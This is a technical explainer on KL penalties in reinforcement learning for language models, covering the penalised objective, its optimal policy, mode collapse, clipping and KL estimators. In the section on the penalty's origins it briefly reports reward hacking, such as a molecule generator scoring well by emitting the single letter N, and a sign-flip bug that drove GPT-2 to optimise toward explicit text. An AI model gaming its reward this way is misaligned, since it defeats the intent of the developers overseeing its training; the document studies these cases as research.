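# KL regularisation in reinforcement learning for language models: effects on outputs, reasoning and internal computation

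## The penalty, the reference policy and the two kinds of training

KL regularisation is used to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning. The training program scores responses that the model writes and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It also subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the earlier version, whose weights stay frozen. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A coefficient, usually written β, sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

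A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually learns to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model has grammar, facts and skills worth keeping. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that reinforcement learning traditionally starts from random behaviour, whereas fine-tuning with it starts from a strong model and so needs some guard against drifting too far from that model.

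### From token probabilities to updates

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The program draws one token and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

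A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities. The language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The frozen earlier model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

To change these probabilities, the program samples a response, obtains a reward for it, and subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward, to get the advantage. It then moves the weights along the gradient of $\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ multiplied by the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the standard form. A positive advantage makes each sampled token more probable in its context, and a negative advantage makes it less probable. For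 example, a reward of 0.7 gives a negative advantage if the baseline is 0.9. Training can only reweight responses that the policy already produces occasionally, because the procedure has no outside source of better ones.

### One step with human preferences, one with a checker

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second neural network supplies the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early example, with Reddit posts as prompts and short summaries as responses. Human labelers first compared pairs of summaries. A reward model, built from the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer, learned to give each summary a score by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$, where σ is the logistic function. The first summary's score minus the second's estimates the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first.

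In each training step of that project, the policy wrote a summary of a post. The reward model scored the finished summary once, and the program subtracted the KL penalty from the score. A third network, the value function, used the text so far to predict the remaining reward, which served as the baseline. The algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation, from Schulman and colleagues) then updated the policy. All three networks were the same size, so the method needs a lot of memory and computation.

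Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Lambert, a member of the team that coined the name while working on the open model Tülu 3, gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The response lists the primes, adds them and puts 77 in a box. A short script extracts the boxed number and returns 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs unit tests.

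Many RLVR systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It has no value function. Instead, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the primes question and one is right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token of the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of the wrong ones about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group adds nothing to the reward-driven update. GRPO applies the KL penalty outside the advantage, so on those questions only the penalty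 can directly change the policy.

RLHF is usually paired with PPO and RLVR with GRPO, but either algorithm can be used for either kind of training. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used it with a learned reward model, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) ran both PPO and GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards.

Checkable answers also make it possible to measure pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves, which is used throughout the literature on RLVR. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both score 50% on pass@1, but at k = 64 the first policy scores nearly 100% and the second still scores 50%. Pass@k at large k therefore shows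 a loss of variety that average accuracy does not, and the KL penalty is one thing that might prevent such a loss.

### The objective

With prompts $x$ drawn from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ from the policy, the objective that training tries to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

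and the divergence for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Both response probabilities are products over tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the ratio breaks up:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

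Here $h_t$ stands for the prompt and all the text before token $t$. Each term on the right, averaged over the choice of the next token, is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of these per-token divergences.

Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, small differences add up. A difference of 0.001 nats per token (the nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural) comes to 10 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens. The sum includes only contexts that the trained policy writes, so the penalty does not measure how the two models would differ on texts that the policy no longer produces.

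There are too many possible responses to compute the average reward or the KL exactly, so programs estimate the KL from the sampled tokens, most often with one of two formulas called K1 and K3. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, which according to *DeepSeekMath* keeps the calculation of advantages simple.

The order of the two distributions matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the trained policy first, is the reverse KL and the usual penalty. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is the forward KL, an average over the reference's samples. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, a reference that gives each a probability of 0.5, and a policy that has moved to 0.8 and 0.2. The reverse KL is

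$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats}$$

and the forward KL is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 \text{ nats}$$

If the first response is right and gets a reward of 1 while the second gets 0, the move raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty subtracts less than 0.01 from that gain. The penalty for the whole move would exceed the gain only if β were above about 1.56.

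In this mild case the two directions nearly agree. They part ways when one of the models gives a response almost no probability:

| Policy | Reference | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.99) | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.637 | 1.614 |

In the second row, the policy has started giving a response that the reference hardly ever gives, and the reverse KL is larger than the forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also reports that the reverse KL grows very large where the base model's probability is near zero. In the third row, the policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference gives half the time. Here the reverse KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693, even if the policy drops the response entirely, while the forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability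 of giving the response approaches zero. The usual penalty therefore penalises new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour fairly lightly, which matters for the variety of a model's answers.

### Clipping and entropy bonuses are different things

PPO and GRPO contain a second device that limits change, and people often confuse it with the KL penalty. Let $\rho$ be the ratio $\pi / \pi_{\text{old}}$ for a sampled token, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the current batch of responses, and let $A$ be the advantage. In place of $\rho A$ the program maximises

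$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, if a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the batch was generated, clipping removes the incentive to raise its probability above 0.12. But, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses, clipping limits neither the ratio nor the KL divergence itself. Updates from other tokens can still push the probability above 0.12 because they change the same weights.

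The more important difference is which policy each method compares against. Clipping uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is reset to the current policy after each batch, so it limits the change per batch but not the total change. Ten rounds of 20% growth take that token's probability from 0.10 to 0.62 without triggering the clip. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference limits the total change because it applies to the full log ratio, here 1.82 nats.

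*DeepSeekMath* uses three policies that change at different intervals. The current policy $\pi$ changes with every update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every batch, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ changes only at the start of a new outer round, when the algorithm resets it to the current policy. In the paper's main run, the policy was updated only once per batch. This meant that $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ were the same model when each update was computed, so every ratio equalled 1 and, of the clip and the KL penalty, only the penalty affected the update.

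Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues also tested a "KL penalty" with a coefficient β, but theirs uses the forward divergence from the most recent policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best clipped version scored 0.82 on a normalised scale, the best KL-penalty version 0.74, and the version with no limit −0.39. These scores don't measure the effect of a penalty toward a fixed reference. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) writes the PPO penalty toward $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the reverse direction, and *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) uses the subscript "old" for the pre-trained model, which nearly everyone else calls the reference. Readers therefore have to check which model the symbol stands for in each paper.

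An entropy bonus, by contrast, has no anchor. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and the bonus rewards spread as such, whether the extra probability goes to sensible tokens or to nonsense. It is related to the penalty all the same, because the reverse KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

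Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. In the worked example it is 0.500 nats, the second part is 0.693, and the difference is the 0.193 found above. Penalising the reverse KL therefore includes an entropy bonus and a penalty on responses that are improbable under the reference. If the reference were uniform, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus would differ only by a constant. Trained language models are far from uniform, so *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* gives its PPO and GRPO baselines both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, with separate coefficients.

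### Why developers added the penalty

The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a small recurrent network that had learned melodies from 30,000 songs. They wanted its tunes to obey rules of music theory, but they knew the rules didn't fully describe good music, so they kept a frozen copy of the network as the prior. Their stated aims were to retain what the network had learned from data and to keep its samples diverse. Training cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to nearly zero. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as if they had been picked at random from the 38 possible actions.

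The same work has an early case of reward hacking, where a model gains reward in a way its designers did not intend. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the model learned to score well by writing the single letter N or long chains of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues dealt with this by adding penalties to the reward itself.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and wrote the reward in the form RLHF still uses, $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They gave several reasons for the second term, the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful, since that model was trained on the original policy's samples. In their tasks of continuing a story in a given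 style, the labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant. Without it, a policy trained for positive sentiment lost both fluency and variety. It produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and two separate continuations of one passage opened with the same words.

A bug in the same project showed that the KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to the reference, can preserve grammar while doing little to control content or correct a wrong goal. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL term, and the resulting policy optimized for negative sentiment while staying near natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else.

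Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL, such as 10 nats, and used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% per step to reach it. The follow-up paper on summaries kept the penalty and gave two of the same reasons for it, encouraging exploration and keeping outputs close to text the reward model had seen.

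The remaining motive for the penalty is to retain the model's skills, and in at least one prominent case the penalty was not enough. Lambert's *Regularization* describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT added a term to the objective that rewarded high probability on ordinary pretraining text, to repair losses on public language benchmarks. GRPO brought the KL penalty to mathematical reasoning in 2024. When a checker replaces the reward model, part of the original case for the penalty no longer applies, because there is no learned score that could become unreliable as the policy drifts. Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

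### Four kinds of evidence

Derivations show what the objective favours if training solves it perfectly, but real runs don't reach that point. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the best attainable reward in one task. After two million training samples, their policies still fell well below it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Only experiments that train the same model with and without the penalty give direct evidence of its effect. But results vary between seeds, as Ziegler and colleagues found, so one run per setting is a poor guide, and most researchers can afford to train only small models.

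Comparing a model before and after training shows how far its answers, weights or activations moved, but not what limited the change. A small KL from the reference doesn't prove that a penalty was used, because reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends to keep the model near its starting point even without one. Lambert distinguishes this implicit regularisation from the explicit kind that developers add. In a run of the OLMo 2 model with β set to zero, which Lambert presents as healthy, the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed.

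Published training recipes record what developers chose for models far larger than those in any academic experiment. They seldom include the comparison runs needed to show the effects of those choices. Lambert also warns that a report may omit a technique its developers used, so the absence of any mention of a KL term is weak evidence that there was none.

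## Theory: which output distribution the penalised objective asks for

If the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, the penalised objective has exactly one best policy for each prompt, given by a short formula. Several disputes about the penalty depend on this formula. The formula is less useful for predicting a particular run, because real training stops short of the optimum and a real network can't set each response's probability separately.

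### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Call their total $Z$ and divide each of them by it:

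$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With that substitution the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The highest possible value is therefore $\beta \log Z$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum this way, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the last line as an identity.

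In the earlier example, two responses have reference probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5e and 0.5, so the optimum is (0.73, 0.27), with an objective value of 0.620. The policy (0.8, 0.2) moves too far from the reference. Its expected reward is 0.8 and its KL penalty is 0.193, so its objective value is 0.607. The shortfall of 0.013 equals its KL divergence from the optimum.

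The optimum depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, because $Z$ absorbs it. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability however high its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). *SAGE* (2026) describes this as exploration confined to the reference's support, the set of responses to which the reference gives nonzero probability.

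The restriction to responses with non-zero reference probability rarely rules anything out, because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. In practice, though, a response can start out too unlikely for the reward to make it likely. At β = 0.04, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by about 7 × 10¹⁰, which still leaves a response that starts at 10⁻³⁰ very unlikely. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states the two assumptions behind the formula, which are that the policy can represent any distribution and that the reference probability is above zero.

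Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The $\beta \log Z$ term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, so their method, DPO, can fit the policy directly to human comparisons with a classification loss. It needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

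### The Bayesian reading

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the same form as a posterior in Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

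The appendix to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the analogy exact by assuming rewards of zero or less, so that $e^{r(y)}$ can serve as the probability of some event given the text $y$. Suppose the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β is equivalent to counting that evidence several times. At β = 0.1, the optimum is the posterior after ten independent verdicts of "inoffensive". Training approximates this posterior by variational inference, searching the distributions that the network can represent for the one with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior.

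On this view, the penalty helps define the goal. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Better exploration or a perfect reward function wouldn't change this, because any probability on a lower-scoring response lowers the average reward. They also distinguish the failure of choosing the wrong posterior from that of approximating the right one badly. A developer can sample from some posteriors without any training, for instance by discarding unacceptable responses and drawing again.

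Whether collapse onto the best response is a fault depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one, but they argue that a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that sampling many answers and taking a vote often beats the single most probable answer. This is a fair argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't show that the reference model's variety is the right amount.

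They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework, arguing that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The claim about degeneration has held up poorly. Many researchers now train reasoning models with β = 0 and get useful results, including Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Listwise Policy Optimization*.

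### Right-or-wrong rewards

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the wrong ones alone. If the reference answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the optimum's success rate $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{1/\beta}$$

A 1% success rate means odds of 1 to 99. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is about 148, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a success rate of 60%.

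| Reference success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | over 99.99% |

As β falls, the penalty changes abruptly from strict to nearly irrelevant, because β appears in an exponent. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal policy solves almost every question that the reference policy solves at least once in a million attempts.

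The formula also shows that removing every wrong answer, while keeping the correct ones in their old proportions, produces a KL of $\ln(1/p)$ from the reference. For a question with a 1% success rate, that is 4.6 nats, however long the response. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.18, while the reward rises by 0.99. If a policy ends up 50 nats from the reference on such a question, at least 45 of those nats come from changes that the reward didn't require, such as different wording.

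These figures apply to the raw reward. GRPO divides the advantage, but not the penalty, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in effect multiplies β by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weaker than the nominal β would imply, especially on questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the reference gives A 8% of the time, B 2% and a wrong answer 90%. The formula multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so A stays four times as likely as B at every positive β. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives A about 80% of the time and B about 20%. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference's distribution conditional on being correct, which is exactly 80% A and 20% B.

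At β = 0, all mixtures of A and B score equally under the objective. A policy that always gives A has an average reward of 1, as does one that always gives B or one that splits them evenly. Any positive β, however small, makes one mixture the unique optimum, but its advantage over the others is proportional to β, so it is tiny when β is tiny.

### How many kinds of answer survive

The ratio between any two responses at the optimum doesn't involve $Z$:

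$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use this ratio to argue that, under common settings, even a perfect solution to the objective would not give every good answer a high probability.

Small differences in reward are one reason the optimal distribution can concentrate on few responses. If the reference finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This matters most in RLHF, where a reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score. Labellers might consider two replies equally good, and the optimal policy would still give one of them almost no probability.

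With right-or-wrong rewards, all correct answers receive the same reward. A correct method that is rare in the reference model therefore stays rare relative to a common one at any positive β, as B did relative to A.

When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, one particular β makes the two responses equally likely:

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

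GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. One group of good outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of about −4.05, and a second group had a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy gave more probability to the first group at β = 0.15 and to the second at β = 0.10. Near the crossover, both groups keep appreciable probability, but at β = 0.01 the ratio is about ten billion to one in favour of the second group.

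If the reference gives every action some probability, the penalised optimum does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the policy cannot collapse, which seems to contradict the above. But the theorem rules out only a probability of exactly zero. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is consistent with the theorem but will never be sampled in practice.

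"Mode collapse" can also mean either that variety declines during training or that the policy fails to spread its probability over all the good answers. For tied rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues establish only the second. The optimum removes wrong answers but keeps the reference's mix of correct ones, whether that mix is lopsided or varied. Their paper's title fits the case of unequal rewards and a small β much better.

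Their remedy is to change the rewards. The program picks one good answer that the reference finds likely, as an anchor, and replaces every other good answer's reward with the anchor's reward plus a bonus. The bonus is β times the amount by which the anchor's log probability under the reference exceeds that answer's. At the new optimum, all good answers are equally likely. In the example with A and B, at β = 0.04, a bonus of only 0.055 makes B as likely as A.

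### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Many papers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. They claim that minimising reverse KL concentrates the policy on a single mode (a peak of the target distribution), while minimising forward KL makes it cover all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this strongly, arguing that methods such as GRPO implicitly minimise a reverse KL to a reward-weighted distribution, so the policy reinforces the first good solution it finds and neglects the others.

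The claim is true when the model is too simple to match its target. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each A or B, and its choice of the second cannot depend on the first. The target gives AA and BB 49% each, and AB and BA 1% each. Always writing AA has a reverse KL of 0.71 nats from the target, and choosing each token by a fair coin flip has 1.27, so reverse KL favours the single mode. Forward KL is infinite for always writing AA and 0.60 nats for the coin flips, so it favours covering both modes, even though the model then writes AB or BA half the time.

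A language model does take the first token into account, so it can match this target exactly. Both divergences are then zero at the same distribution, so the choice of direction does not determine whether the best fit has one mode or many. In simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with several peaks behaves as the textbook claim predicts, but a flexible distribution recovers the peaks with either divergence.

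Another gap in Li and colleagues' argument is that it assumes a single best response. They start from an objective with an entropy bonus, let its coefficient go to zero, and take the limiting target to be the one trajectory with the highest reward. If a thousand correct answers tie for the highest reward, the limit is a uniform distribution over all thousand. Their argument fits graded problems better, such as the route-planning and covering tasks they train on, where few solutions come close to the best. Their alternative to GRPO scores higher on those tasks, but in practice it matches distributions by squared error, so its success is not a clean test of forward KL.

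It also matters which divergence someone proposes to reverse. The penalty compares the policy with the reference, whereas the divergence that training implicitly minimises compares it with $\pi^*$. GX-Chen and colleagues derive what happens when the penalty itself becomes a forward KL. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a different family of distributions from $\pi^*$. They also prove that, for general rewards, training on this objective is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, so intuitions about forward KL don't carry over.

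For the question that the reference gets right 1% of the time, the two penalties lead to these success rates:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 96% |

At small β, the forward penalty leaves a share of wrong answers roughly equal to β. It keeps the policy from dropping responses that the reference gives, and on a hard question most of those are wrong. Among correct answers it preserves the reference's ratios, as the reverse penalty does, so in our example A would still be four times as likely as B. The two penalties differ again on responses that the reference never gives. The forward penalty does not directly penalise these, and its optimum can include them if their reward is higher than that of anything the reference produces.

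### Between the starting point and the optimum

The mode-seeking claim is partly true when training is incomplete. In the simplest model of a policy, with one adjustable score (a logit) for each response, gradient ascent on the reward changes each logit in proportion to the response's current probability times its advantage. The logit of answer A, at 8%, therefore initially rises four times as fast as that of answer B, at 2%, although both earn the same reward. The penalty should eventually restore the 80–20 ratio, but the strength of its correction is proportional to β. If the policy stops producing B altogether, the samples contain nothing that could restore it.

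GX-Chen and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. The optimum never reverses the reference's order among tied answers, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have been at the optimum, and the design of the objective can't be the whole explanation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty counteracts this but prevents collapse only if the developer tunes it carefully. That explanation fits these runs better than it fits the optimum for tied rewards.

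Sampling also limits what training can achieve. In the table of success rates, a question that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of a correct answer reaches near certainty at β = 0.04. But if the training program draws 64 answers to that question, the chance that any is correct is about 0.006%, and without a correct answer there is no reward to learn from.

Stopping training early can have much the same effect as a KL penalty. Qu and colleagues analyse an idealised procedure with no fixed reference policy, in which each update exactly maximises the reward minus τ times the KL from the most recent policy. After $t$ updates the policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{t r/\tau}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. This is the optimum for a penalty toward the starting policy with β = τ/t. With τ = 1, ten updates give the β = 0.1 optimum and a hundred give the β = 0.01 optimum. Training with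 the explicit penalty eventually settles, whereas under this procedure the policy becomes sharper for as long as training continues.

Real updates are far from exact, so the equivalence is only a guide. But it agrees with *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of models that predict text, which says that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping a run at a chosen KL. It also expresses doubt that the Bayesian result holds for implicit regularisation. In the idealised case, though, early stopping does reach the same family of distributions as an explicit penalty.

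This may also help explain why average reward during RLHF training tends to rise linearly with the square root of the KL from the starting model, which Korbak and colleagues could not derive from the Bayesian view. If the reference's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average reward of the optimum at any β is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ higher than the reference's. A run that passed through these optima one after another would trace such a line. The formula doesn't explain why actual training should stay near that path.

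The largest gap in the derivation is that it treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own $Z$, while a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that helps with one alters the answers to others. A network that can match any target distribution for a single prompt may be unable to match thousands of them at once, in which case the direction of the divergence could matter again.

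Pass@k can help detect such effects. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum has a higher success rate than the reference, and therefore a higher pass@k at every k, on every training question that the reference sometimes but not always gets right. If a trained model's pass@k falls below the reference's on these questions, the optimum of the penalised objective cannot explain the drop, so the cause must be incomplete training or interference between prompts. The optimum's advantage may not hold on prompts outside the training set, because the reward and the penalty are averaged over training prompts only.

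## How the penalty is estimated and what its gradient does

The optimum derived in the previous section assumes the exact reverse KL. A training program can only estimate it from samples, and the estimate changes the model only through its gradient. Several popular implementations estimate the KL correctly on average but use the gradient of a different quantity. One has a penalty whose gradient averages to zero, so on average it does not keep the policy close to the reference. Another can push the policy away from the reference.

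### Three formulas for one quantity

With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens there are about 10⁵¹¹⁴ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, far too many to sum over, so the program averages a formula over a few samples. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described three such formulas in a blog post, and researchers now call them K1, K2 and K3. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. Then

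$$\text{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \text{K2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \log u$$

K1 is the log ratio from the definition of the KL divergence, so its expected value under the policy is exactly the KL. But single values vary a lot and can be negative. K3 adds $u - 1$ to K1. Multiplying each ratio $u$ by $\pi$ and summing gives the total of the reference's probabilities, which is 1. The expected value of $u - 1$ is therefore zero, so adding it doesn't change the expected value of the estimate. The added term cancels much of K1's noise when the two models are close, and it makes every value zero or positive. K2 is also never negative, but its expected value only approximates the KL.

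For the policy (0.8, 0.2) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), whose true reverse KL is 0.193 nats, the formulas give these values:

| Formula | First token | Second token | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

K1 would need about eight times as many samples as K3 to reach the same precision. This is a good reason to use K3 to monitor how far a policy has drifted, at least while the drift is small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that K3's variance can become very large, or even infinite, when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference gives often.

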